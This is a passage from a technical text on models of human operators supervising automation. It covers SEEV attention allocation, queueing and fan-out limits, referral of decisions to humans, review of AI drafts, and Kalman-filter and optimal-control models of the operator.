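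The landing approaches revealed a deeper problem with bandwidth, which is that controlling a process well makes its gauge look as if it hardly needs attention. One pilot tended to look less at the instruments that the sampling theorem ranked highest. He was apparently watching the landing guidance needles closely and correcting every small deviation, so those signals had only about a seventh of the power that they had for another pilot.

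An operator supervising automatic control has a different task, because the computer keeps the needle still. If the operator looked at the instruments as often as when flying by hand, automation would reduce the manual work but not the work of watching. Senders and colleagues expected the operator to look at the instruments more like a monitor than like a controller, but their experiment did not test this.

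### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Carbonell's model needs a record of every signal and a forecast for every instrument. The SEEV model is much simpler. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe it as a weighted sum in which effort counts against a look. With *s*, *e*, *x* and *v* as the weights, it can be written as

attraction of an area = *s* × salience − *e* × effort + *x* × expectancy + *v* × value

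A separate model calculates salience from the contrast between the area and its background. Effort increases with the distance the eyes have to move. Expectancy usually comes from bandwidth, because a display that changes often is more likely to show something new. Value is the priority of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. For example, a fuel gauge has little relevance to staying level, even if that task has the highest priority.

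Suppose salience and effort are the same for all four pumps' gauges. On a scale from 0 to 1, expectancy is 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for pumps A to D, in proportion to bandwidth, and value is 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, in proportion to loss. Adding the two with equal weights gives totals of 1.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1. If the operator divides looks in proportion to these totals, A and D get 31 per cent each, C gets 20 and B gets 17. These shares depend heavily on the choice of weights and ratings. For example, doubling the weight on value raises D's share to 40 per cent and cuts A's to 23.

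Modellers can take some of these figures from the panel and the signals, but they have to judge the others or fit them to data. Wickens and colleagues rated the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, 0.7 for both bandwidth and value, and the view out of the window 0.3. They chose these ratings to reproduce the proportions of gaze recorded in earlier flight simulations.

Researchers usually test SEEV against the percentage of time people spend looking at each area. In three simulator studies of light aircraft, the model accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in these percentages. In a simulator of the more automated Boeing 747 cockpit, it accounted for 75 per cent. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) use SEEV to guide the eyes of the simulated operator in MIDAS, a NASA program for modelling people at work.

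### From average gaze to missed events

A model can reproduce these percentages and still be wrong about what people miss. Suppose a gauge gets one in ten of an operator's glances, and each glance lasts 0.4 seconds. An operator who looks at the gauge on every tenth glance will always see a warning that lasts 4 seconds. One who chooses every glance at random has about a 14 per cent chance of missing even a warning that lasts 7.5 seconds, although the gauge gets the same share of the operator's time. An operator who becomes absorbed in another display for half a minute will miss more, and can still restore the average by looking at the gauge more often later.

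Wickens and colleagues used an extended version called N-SEEV, in which the N stands for noticing, to predict misses directly. The simulated eyes move around the cockpit according to SEEV, at two fixations a second. When an event occurs, the program records how long the eyes take to reach it. It repeats this 1,000 times for each situation and counts the event as missed if the eyes take more than 7.5 seconds.

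The researchers compared the results with miss rates from 25 studies of pilots in realistic simulators. The events included other aircraft in the way, vehicles or aircraft on the runway, and warning lights in the cockpit. Overall, the pilots missed 32 per cent of these events. They missed half of the events outside the window that came as a complete surprise, but 23 per cent of those that followed an earlier failure in the experiment. A "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that shows the planned route as a path to fly along, drew the pilots' eyes inside. They missed 55 per cent of the complete surprises outside with it and 33 per cent without it.

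Across six conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. In each of three comparisons, the model also correctly predicted which condition would have more misses. Predicting misses was a harder test than matching average gaze, because the original model of eye movements had not been designed for unexpected events.

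The numerical agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variance, and six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten. The observed rates all lay between 23 and 55 per cent, so guessing 39 per cent for every condition would have been off by at most 16 points. Wickens and colleagues also had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit, except that it gave the best fit to an earlier experiment and the best correlation with these miss rates.

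The largest discrepancy was in the effect of complete surprise, which raised the miss rate 2.7 times as much in the studies as in the model. Part of the difference may come from the highway display, which more pilots were using in the studies of complete surprises. But a first failure may also differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot may never have considered that it could happen. Wickens and colleagues had treated the difference as one of degree, by lowering one rating from 0.2 to 0.

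N-SEEV also treats every look at the event within the time limit as a success, so it cannot count a miss when an operator looks at a changed display but fails to notice the change. A closer test would record where people were looking when each event occurred, how long their eyes took to reach it and whether they then reported it.

Wickens and colleagues have applied the model to cockpits that do not yet exist. It predicted that pilots would miss 52 per cent of completely unexpected events outside the window if they had to keep their own distance from other traffic by watching a cockpit display. If they were also dealing with an engine failure, the figure rose to 83 per cent. A designer can reasonably use these results to decide which procedure to test first in a simulator, but the percentages are much less certain than their order.

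## Dividing time among tasks: queues, scheduling and operator capacity

Responding to a gauge reading may take an operator several minutes. When a pump malfunctions, the operator has to find the cause, change the settings and check that the change has worked. If another pump needs attention in the meantime, it has to wait. Carbonell modelled instruments as customers in a queue, waiting for the pilot to look at them, and the same mathematics applies to tasks waiting for an operator.

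Suppose the pumps send 0.5 requests for help a minute, and each takes the operator 1.5 minutes on average. The operator is then busy for 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 per cent of the time. Queueing theorists call this share the utilisation, *ρ*. If requests arrive at random and service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

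time to completion = *s*/(1 − *ρ*)

Here *s* is the mean service time. The result is 1.5/0.25 = 6 minutes, including 4.5 minutes of waiting. If the pumps send a fifth more requests, or 0.6 a minute, utilisation rises to 90 per cent and the mean time rises two and a half times, to 15 minutes. At 0.66 requests a minute, the operator is busy 99 per cent of the time and the mean time is two and a half hours. At 100 per cent utilisation, the queue grows without limit.

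Delay rises steeply as the operator gets busier because requests come in clumps. The operator cannot use idle time before a burst to handle the requests that arrive in it, and a busier operator takes longer to clear each backlog.

Variation in the length of the jobs matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the general formula for random arrivals:

mean wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*

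The term *c*² is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their mean, and for exponential times it is 1. If every request took exactly 1.5 minutes, *c*² would be 0 and the waits would halve, from 13.5 to 6.75 minutes at 90 per cent utilisation. A designer can therefore shorten the queue by eliminating the rare long jobs, even if the average job takes as long as before. The formula underestimates waits in many control rooms, because one fault can set off several alarms together and such bursts lengthen the queue.

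The order of service also affects the cost. Suppose B needs 1 minute of help and D needs 8, and that B is losing $20 a minute and D $100, as in the first table. Serving D first makes B wait 8 minutes, which costs $160. Serving B first makes D wait 1 minute, which costs $100, so B should go first even though D loses money five times as fast. The general rule is to divide each job's cost of delay per minute by its length and start with the job that has the largest result, here B, with 20 against 12.5 for D.

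### Pilots, computers and deadlines

In 1978 Walden and Rouse applied queueing theory to a pilot who must fly an aircraft and also handle events in its subsystems. In their model, the pilot is the server, and the events are customers that compete with flying for the pilot's time. They estimated the model's parameters from an experiment with a simulated flight management task. Schmidt modelled the workload of air traffic controllers as a queue in the same year.

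In 1979 Chu and Rouse added a second server, a computer that could handle subsystem events for the pilot. Under their policy, the computer starts helping when the queue reaches a certain length and stops when the queue has shortened. In their simulated flights, the computer's help improved performance and the participants' ratings, and switching it on and off with the load reduced waits further. In the queueing formula, delays rise steeply as the operator gets busier, so a little help at busy moments can shorten them considerably. If a computer took one in six of the requests from the operator at 90 per cent utilisation, the arrival rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 a minute, and the mean time to completion from 15 minutes to 6.

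An operator whose queue has deadlines has to plan ahead. Suppose one job is worth $60, takes 4 minutes and must be finished within 8, while another is worth $20, takes 2 minutes and must be finished within 2. An operator who starts with the more valuable job misses the other deadline and earns $60, but doing the smaller job first leaves time for both and earns $80.

Tulga and Sheridan studied choices of this kind in 1980. Tasks appeared at random on a screen as rectangles moving towards a deadline. The dimensions of each rectangle showed how long the task would take and how much it was worth per unit of time, and participants decided which one to work on. Tulga and Sheridan compared the participants' choices with those of an algorithm that calculated the best allocation of effort. When the load became heavy, participants largely stopped planning ahead and did whatever was most urgent. They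 rated their workload higher as demands increased, but lower once there was too much to do and they had given up trying to do everything.

Because of that last finding, designers who measure workload by asking operators also need to count missed deadlines. A moderate rating could come from an operator with time to spare or from one who has stopped trying to keep up.

### How many machines can one person run?

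In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure of capacity for people who control robots. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1

If a pump runs for 9 minutes on its own and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others while it runs. The fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4.

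That answer assumes a perfect timetable, with each pump asking for help just as the operator finishes with another. Real pumps ask at irregular moments. If both times vary exponentially around the same averages, queueing theory gives these results:

| Pumps | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait for attention (minutes) | Average number of pumps running on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
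| 3 | 65% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 7.0 | 2.8 |

With four pumps, the operator is idle for a fifth of the time, yet each pump waits for attention about as long as the operator then takes to serve it. A perfect timetable would keep three pumps running on their own at every moment, but with random timing only 2.4 do so on average. Waits grow less sharply than in the earlier example because a pump that is already waiting sends no new requests.

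The usual correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time. With four pumps this gives 9/(3 + 3.1) + 1 = 2.5, so four are too many. With three pumps the wait is shorter and the formula gives 2.9, so the operator's capacity is about three.

A machine may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. This happens when the operator loses situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what each machine is doing and will need next. If the operator of three pumps takes an extra minute to notice each request, the fan-out falls to about 2.6. In 2008 Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising several identical, independent drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the delay came from lost situation awareness. Capacity fell by 36 per cent even when the drones were so automated that the operator only had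 to deal with exceptions. More automation shortens the queue for the operator's attention, but the operator may still not know when to step in.

When one person directs a team of robots, adding more robots can lower the team's performance. In the first study that Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) analyse in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, 16 participants each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect as many as possible of 22 tokens from an unfamiliar building and get out. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. The average score was highest with four to six robots. The number of tokens collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots left inside rose with every increase in team size.

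Neither the fan-out formula nor the table predicts this decline, because in both, adding a machine never lowers performance. Participants with eight robots could have left two outside and scored as well as with six. Three did so, but most sent too many in and spent the last minute hurrying robots out empty-handed. Crandall and colleagues liken this to earlier experiments by Sheridan and Tulga, in which operators could not work out the best scheduling rules. Capacity therefore depends partly on whether the operator recognises when to leave a machine unused.

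The researchers then tried to do the scheduling for the operator. They built a simulation from measurements of four things: how a robot's state changes during an interaction, how it changes when the robot is left alone, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which one they choose. They used it to search for the best priority order in each minute of the mission. The simulation predicted that following this schedule with eight robots would raise the score by nearly three points.

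Twelve new participants tested the schedule. They chose robots themselves, or saw the recommended ones highlighted, or pressed "Next" and let the computer choose. Scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the computer chose. In that condition, interactions took 1.6 seconds longer than when participants chose for themselves, partly because participants had to find out what was happening with a robot they had not picked. After the researchers entered the longer interaction times into the simulation, its predictions for tokens and lost robots fell within the margin of error.

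With only 12 participants, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it does reveal a weakness in the method, which assumes that a new schedule doesn't change how long interactions last. Even a more sensitive mouse wheel on an upgraded computer made the first predictions inaccurate, because it cut the average visual search time from 20 seconds to 15.

### When more time buys more accuracy

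A pump repair is finished only when the pump works again, so the job determines how long the operator spends on it. When judging whether a camera picture shows an intruder, for example, the operator can stop at any moment, though stopping sooner raises the risk of error. The operator therefore has to choose how to divide time among decisions.

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low for the first few seconds, rises quickly and then levels off. In their example, the chance of a correct decision after *t* seconds is 1/(1 + e^(5 − *t*)), which is 12 per cent after 3 seconds and 92 per cent after 7.5. An operator with 30 seconds for ten identical tasks could divide the time in several ways:

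| Tasks attempted | Seconds for each | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.98 |

The best policy is to skip six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. Dividing the time equally among all ten would give each task three seconds, which is nearly useless because the curve only becomes steep later.

If there is no fixed time limit but every waiting task loses value, the operator should choose the time *t* that maximises accuracy minus *c* × *n* × *t*, where *n* is the number of tasks on hand and *c* is the loss per second for each. With ten tasks and a loss of 0.02 a second for each, the operator should skip four, spend 6.8 seconds on the next, and gradually increase the time to 8.9 seconds for the last. As the queue gets longer, the best time per task shrinks to a critical value and then drops to zero, so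 the operator should either give a task at least that critical time or skip it.

These gains are larger than they would be in practice, because the formula gives a skipped task almost no chance of a correct answer. An operator who has to answer yes or no can be right half the time by guessing. With guessing included, dividing the time equally yields about 5.6 correct answers out of ten, and concentrating on four tasks yields 6.9.

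The advice to skip tasks depends on the S shape. Srivastava and colleagues point out that if accuracy rises fastest at the start and ever more slowly afterwards, the operator should divide the time equally among the tasks. The drift-diffusion model, a widely used model of decision-making, gives such a curve in its simplest form. In this model, evidence accumulates in favour of the right answer at an average rate *μ*, with random disturbances of size *σ*. An unbiased operator who must answer after *t* seconds is right with probability Φ(*μ*√*t*/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean.

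*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses 0.3 for *μ* and 1 for *σ* in a simulated surveillance mission. With those values and time in seconds, spending 3 seconds on each of ten tasks gives 7.0 correct answers on average, while spending 7.5 seconds on four and guessing the rest gives 6.2. If an operator needs time to get started, accuracy again follows an S-shaped curve over time. When the first 2 seconds on each task yield no evidence, skipping two tasks is best, but it gains less than a tenth of a correct answer over dividing the time equally among all ten. A designer should therefore measure how operators' accuracy rises with time before building a system that has them skip tasks.

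### When to let the operator rest

The operator's speed may also depend on how busy they have been. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, represent recent workload by a number *x* between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*)/*τ*

Here *b* is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and *τ* sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. The model draws on the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, under which people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Service time is therefore longest when *x* is very low or very high.

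Holding back each new task until *x* falls below a fixed threshold lets the operator handle the highest rate of arrivals. No task is lost, but the operator sometimes rests while work is waiting. Suppose an operator takes 3 minutes per task when working without a break, but 2 minutes when their recent workload is 80 per cent. Resting for half a minute after every 2-minute task keeps the average workload at 80 per cent, so the operator completes 24 tasks an hour instead of 20. Resting increases output only if overwork slows the operator down enough. If the operator took 2.4 minutes per task without breaks, working nonstop would be faster.

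Savla and Frazzoli (2011), in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, describe the experimental justification for the U-shaped curve as loose. They also prove that the operator can sustain a higher arrival rate when jobs vary in length than when all jobs have the average length. This is compatible with the longer waits that variation causes in an ordinary queue, because the result concerns the arrival rate at which the backlog stays finite, not how long each job waits. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, call their evidence from human operators preliminary.

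Srivastava and colleagues combine workload with the accuracy model. They assume that too much or too little work delays when the operator starts taking in evidence but does not affect how fast the evidence accumulates. When recent workload *x* passes a threshold, their system recommends a rest of *τ* ln(*x*/*x*₀), where *x*₀ is the best level and *τ* is the time constant for the fall in workload during rest. If *τ* is 10 minutes, lowering workload from 0.9 to 0.6 takes about 4 minutes. They also include fatigue over the day and fading memories of earlier tasks, but treat these as constant when planning the next few decisions.

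*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) models an operator who can rest, skip a task, or do it with normal or high care, as an airport screener might when inspecting luggage. Careful work earns a larger reward but takes longer and is more tiring. The best action depends on the queue length and the operator's mental state. When the operator's workload is above the ideal level, the typical policy is to work carefully while the queue is short, then switch to normal work as it grows, then rest, and finally skip tasks when the queue is very long. An operator below the ideal level has no reason to rest, so the policy goes straight from normal work to skipping.

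For some arrival rates, the calculated policy recommends skipping at a medium queue length and returning to normal work at a longer one. Gupta and Srivastava worry that operators would distrust a system that kept changing its advice, and they prove that a policy without such reversals is optimal if the actions differ enough in how long they take. Their proof assumes that the operator's mental state is known exactly, for example from brain or eye measurements, and that the operator follows the system's advice. They did not test the policy on people.

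### Choosing which decisions to refer to a person

An automated classifier can shorten the queue by deciding the easy cases itself. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, calculate which cases it should pass to an operator whose accuracy falls as the number of referrals rises. For each case they define a referral index:

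index = expected cost if the automation decides − expected cost if the operator decides

The second cost depends on how many cases the operator receives. For each possible number of cases, the system adds up that many of the highest indices, then chooses the number with the largest total.

Their experiment used a simulated radar screen, on which participants classified objects as hostile or non-hostile by following a decision tree. Participants lost 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. An operator who followed the tree correctly would detect 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6 per cent of the others. Suppose the automation estimates a 20 per cent chance that an object is hostile. If it decides alone, its best choice is "non-hostile", with an expected loss of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points. If it refers the object to an operator who follows the tree correctly,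 the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.046 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.13 × 12 = 0.61, so the index is 2.4 − 0.61 = 1.79.

In a simple approximation that matched the data fairly well, the operator has time for ten objects in a two-minute round, and the computer classifies any other referred objects at random. Referring ten objects like this one then saves 17.9 points, but referring 15 saves only 7.9, because the extra five get random answers, which are worse than the automation's own.

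To measure the effect of load, Kaza and colleagues gave participants 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects a round. They used those measurements to design two policies, which they compared on 14 other people. From each batch of 30 objects, the blind policy referred seven at random, while the optimal policy used the referral index and rarely referred more than nine. The optimal policy had a significantly lower average cost (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

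In simulations, the optimal policy's cost was at least 15 per cent lower than the blind policy's. Most of this advantage probably came from choosing the right objects to refer rather than from adjusting their number, because a third policy, which referred the most useful objects but kept their number constant, did almost as well as the optimal one. A control room that prefers a steady workload may therefore lose little by keeping the number of referrals constant.

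Kaza and colleagues also excluded from their measurements of load anyone who completed fewer than 55 per cent of the objects, which removed 10 of the 28 participants in the first experiment. If those people found the pace too fast, the curves describe a more capable group than the full set of participants, and a system based on those curves would send slower operators too much work. The random answers for unfinished objects also account for part of the measured fall in accuracy.

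### Reviewing the output of faster AI

Generative AI changes the queue differently, because it produces a draft almost at once and a person then has to check it. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team whose tasks go either to people alone or to AI followed by human review. In their model, reviewers miss some errors, which come back later as extra work for the same team.

In the main example, a manual task takes 1 hour on average, with little variation (*c*² = 0.10). Every AI-assisted task needs half an hour of review, and 15 per cent have errors that take an average of 2.3 hours to fix. AI therefore lowers the average human time to 0.85 hours but raises *c*² to 1.25. With 0.5 tasks arriving an hour, AI increases the mean wait before the team starts a task from 33 minutes to 42, despite the shorter average task time. Above 0.76 tasks an hour, AI shortens the wait, because the manual team is close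 to its limit and needs the time that AI saves. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait falls from about 5 hours to about 3.

The harm looks much smaller when measured by the total time from a task's arrival to its completion. At 0.5 tasks an hour, that time averages 93 minutes by either route, because the longer wait cancels out the shorter work. According to the formulas, the AI route is slower only when between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks arrive an hour, and never by much more than a minute. This example is therefore weak evidence that AI slows a workflow down, although the difference could be much larger if errors were rarer but took longer to fix.

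If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and a team can supply only one hour of attention in that time, it cannot keep up by hand. It must send at least 61 per cent of the tasks through AI to stop the backlog from growing. This works only because review and rework together take less human time than doing the task manually. The AI's drafting speed does not affect the calculation.

A long queue also changes how carefully people should check. Suppose a draft has a probability *π* of containing an error, an escaped error costs *K*, and each hour of review removes the remaining risk at a rate *κ*. The first moments of review are then worth *κKπ* an hour. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs *θ* in delays to other tasks, review is worthwhile only when

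*π* > *θ*/(*κK*)

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate *θ* from the queue itself. In one example, riskier drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. These drafts need more review and cause more rework, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold for checking a draft from a 10.6 per cent chance of error to 32.9 per cent. A draft with a 30 per cent chance of error gets about half an hour of review before the change and none after it.

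This is the best policy for a reviewer who knows every cost and probability, so fewer checks at busy times do not necessarily mean that staff have become careless. But if the team sets *K* too low, for instance by leaving out errors that customers or other departments have to fix, the rule will lead it to skip checks it should make. Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate the model with values they chose rather than workplace measurements, and they treat all the reviewers as a single server with a fixed capacity.

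## Estimating what the process is doing: the operator as a filter

The operator can judge what a pump is doing now by combining an imperfect gauge reading with what the internal model predicts. Engineers call this state estimation. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Several models of supervision use it to represent the operator's thinking between looking at a gauge and deciding what to do.

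### Weighing a reading against a prediction

Suppose *x* is the operator's latest estimate of how far the pressure is from its target, and *P* is the variance of the error in that estimate. Before the next reading, the internal model gives a prediction, *m*, whose error has variance *M*:

*m* = *ax* + *bu*

*M* = *a*²*P* + *Q*

The constant *a* describes what the pressure does if left alone. It is 1 if the pressure stays where it is, and 0.5 if half of any departure from the target disappears before the next reading. The control action is *u*, and each unit of it changes the pressure by *b*. *Q* is the variance of unpredictable changes in pressure, such as those caused by customers opening their taps.

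The operator then takes a reading, *y*, whose error has variance *R*, and revises the estimate:

*K* = *M*/(*M* + *R*)

new *x* = *m* + *K*(*y* − *m*)

new *P* = (1 − *K*)*M*

The gain, *K*, is the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the operator accepts. With a gain of 1, the operator believes the gauge completely, and with a gain of 0, the operator ignores it. The difference, *y* − *m*, is called the residual, and it can also be evidence that something has failed.

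For example, an operator might predict a pressure of 5.0 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, and read the gauge with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. In squared tenths of a bar, the variances are 4 and 1. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so a reading of 5.5 bar raises the estimate to 5.4 bar. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, a standard deviation of about 0.09 bar. If the operator is busy with other gauges and the reading variance rises to 4, the gain falls to 0.5. The same reading then raises the estimate only to 5.25 bar and leaves a variance of 2, a standard deviation of about 0.14 bar. The hurried reading still helps, because combining a prediction with a reading always leaves a smaller variance than either has alone.

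Uncertainty grows again before the next look. If *a* is 1 and *Q* is 3.2, the attentive operator's variance rises from 0.8 back to 4, and the cycle repeats. The busy operator's variance settles at about 2.3 after each reading, nearly three times the attentive operator's 0.8.

The full filter handles many variables at once and can estimate quantities that no instrument measures. Suppose the operator knows that the pressure was exactly 5.0 bar a minute ago. The operator's best guess is that it has been steady since, but its rate of change has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar a minute. All the uncertainty about the present pressure comes from this unknown rate, so the gain of 0.8 applies to both. A reading of 4.5 bar changes the estimated pressure to 4.6 bar and the estimated rate to a fall of 0.4 bar a minute, so the operator can detect a leak with a gauge that shows only pressure.

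### A filter inside a simulated pilot

The optimal control model simulates a person using a Kalman filter as one component. David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, published their main account of it in 1970. They were modelling manual control, such as a pilot using a stick to keep an aircraft on course despite gusts. Kleinman and Baron (1971) set out the equations in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*. They assume that a trained and motivated person performs as well as possible within certain human limits, and they represent each limit separately in the control loop.

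The loop begins with the display. A person looking at a pointer can see its position and its speed, but not its acceleration. Observation noise corrupts both, and it stands for misreading and for much of the general variability of human responses. In earlier measurements, its strength was roughly proportional to the size of the signal:

noise strength = 0.01π × mean square of the signal

If a pump's pressure has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, an operator who watches a nearly still pointer for one second and averages what they see would have an error of about 0.035 bar. A modeller can sharply increase the observation noise for pointer movements too small to see.

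The noisy signal then passes through a delay, usually of 0.15 to 0.25 seconds, which combines the delays of the eyes, brain and muscles. The Kalman filter turns the delayed signal into the best estimate of the state as it was one delay ago, and a predictor runs the internal model forward from that estimate to the present. The delay hardly matters in a waterworks, where a pressure falling at 0.4 bar a minute changes by about a thousandth of a bar in 0.2 seconds. It matters more for an aircraft drifting sideways at 10 metres a second, which moves 2 metres in that time.

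Next comes the control law, which multiplies each part of the estimated state by a constant and adds the results to give a command. The constants are the ones that minimise a cost of this form:

cost = *q* × mean squared error + *r* × mean squared control + *g* × mean squared rate of change of control

The weights *q*, *r* and *g* represent how much the person minds missing the target, moving the stick far and moving it fast. The penalty on fast movements makes the hand lag behind the command by about 0.1 seconds, much like the lag of real muscles.

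Finally, motor noise makes the hand's movement differ slightly from the command. Kleinman and Baron had hoped to leave it out by treating all human randomness as observation noise, but in some tasks the filter then made no use of the display. If a vehicle's position depends only on the person's own commands, a filter given those exact commands can calculate the position by adding them up, without any readings from the display. Real people cannot do this, and including a small amount of motor noise prevents the model from doing it too.

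Both kinds of noise depend on how much the signals vary, and the signals vary more when there is more noise. The modeller must therefore repeat the calculation until the noise and the signals are consistent.

### How well the model fits tracking data

In the basic experiments, three or four people used a control stick to keep a pointer's error as small as possible. The stick set the position of the simulated vehicle, its speed or its acceleration. Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control*, compares the scores from these tasks, and from two simulated aircraft, with the model's:

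| What the person controlled | Mean squared error, measured | Predicted | Mean squared control, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Speed | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.83 |
| Acceleration | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Aircraft roll | 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.086 |

Every prediction was within 14 per cent of the measured value. The model also reproduced how strongly and how late people responded to disturbances of different frequencies, and how much of their movement was random.

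These results were only partly predictions, because Kleinman and Baron adjusted some of the model's values. They chose a lag of 0.08 seconds for the speed task because it fitted slightly better than 0.1, and they used a delay of 0.21 seconds for acceleration but 0.15 for the other two basic tasks. They had also found the amount of motor noise by fitting the model to simple tracking data. Still, the tasks call for quite different ways of moving the stick, and the model reproduced those differences with almost the same set of human limits. A study of short-runway aircraft provides stronger evidence. Kleinman and Killingsworth first predicted how pilots would handle the last moments of a landing and then compared the results with test data. Baron describes the agreement as very good.

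Neither result shows that the brain contains a Kalman filter. The model is normative. Kleinman and Baron say it can suggest why a feature of human control exists, but not whether the feature arises in the arm or the head.

### Attention as a change in noise

A pilot or control-room operator has several displays and cannot attend fully to all of them. Levison, Elkind and Ward (1971), in *Studies of Multivariable Manual Control Systems*, assume that people carry out several tasks in parallel and share a fixed amount of mental processing capacity among them. In the optimal control model, a display that gets a smaller share becomes noisier. The usual rule is

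noise = noise at full attention/*f*

where *f* is the display's share of attention. A quarter share makes the noise four times as strong, which is the change that lowered the gain from 0.8 to 0.5 in the pump example.

Senders's sampling model instead treats attention as a series of glances, each at one dial. Kleinman and Baron combine the two approaches by making the noise depend on where the operator is looking. An instrument then has little noise when the operator looks straight at it, and more when they see it only from the corner of the eye.

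The rule also gives a measure of workload, the share of attention a task needs to reach a given standard. Suppose the operator of the drifting pump has to keep the variance after each reading at or below 1.6, a standard deviation of about 0.13 bar. By the filter equations, the reading variance can then be at most 2.4. That requires 1/2.4, or 42 per cent, of the operator's attention, so one person could monitor two such pumps but not three.

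To test the idea, Levison and colleagues had people control four independent vehicles at once, each with its own display. In the main test, participants looked at one display and followed the other three with peripheral vision. The researchers first fitted the model to each display on its own, and the errors from these separate tasks added up to 1.7. The model predicted that doing all four tasks together would raise the total to 4.2, and the measured total was 4.1.

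The predictions for individual displays were less accurate. On the central display, which participants were looking at, the model predicted an error of 0.49, but the measured error was 0.27. Participants did somewhat worse than predicted on one of the peripheral displays, which suggests that they gave the central one more than the optimal share of their attention. Baron explains that the total error in this task hardly depended on how people divided their attention, so they had little reason to find the best division.

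The same is true of the pump example. If two gauges are equally important and each prediction has a variance of 4, an equal split of attention leaves a total variance of 2.67. A 70 to 30 split leaves 2.87, only 8 per cent more. The total score in the four-display test is therefore good evidence that sharing attention makes people's information noisier, but weak evidence about whether they share it optimally.

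### From steering to monitoring

Supervisors of automation steer much less than these participants did. The optimal control model is fairly easy to adapt to supervisors because it has separate parts for estimating the state and acting on it. A modeller can keep the observation noise, delay, filter and predictor, and replace the control law with a decision rule.

Levison and Tanner applied this kind of model in 1971 to people judging whether a signal mixed with noise was within set limits. Monitoring the four pumps is a similar problem. Suppose the operator expects 5.0 bar, the gauge shows 5.8 and the upper limit is 5.6. With full attention on the gauge, the operator's new estimate is 5.64 bar, and the chance that the pressure is above the limit is 67 per cent. With only a quarter of their attention on it, the operator gives the reading less weight, so the estimate is 5.4 bar and the chance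 is 8 per cent. If an unnecessary shutdown is as bad as a missed excursion, the best rule is to shut the pump down when the chance exceeds 50 per cent. The operator should therefore shut it down in the first case and look again in the second. Levison and Tanner's predictions agreed well with their data at various levels of noise.

Kleinman and Curry (1977), in *Some New Control Theoretic Models for Human Operator Display Monitoring*, developed two models of a person monitoring an automatically controlled system. The operator looks at the instruments to detect failures quickly in one model, and to estimate the system's state as accurately as possible in the other. They related both models to Senders's and to a rule of equal attention, and concluded in favour of combining failure detection with state estimation.

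The two aims can lead an operator to look in different places. The pressure at pump D changes slowly, so an operator with a good internal model can predict it for a minute or more, and another reading adds little to the estimate. But the prediction is reliable only if pump D is working normally, and the operator has to look at the gauge to check that. An operator who followed a pure estimation model would therefore leave a slow, predictable pump unread for longer than is sensible.

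Baron thought that the same methods would suit supervisory control more generally. He pointed to Muralidharan and Baron's model of a ground operator overseeing several remotely piloted vehicles, although nobody had yet tested the model in an experiment.

### Slow processes

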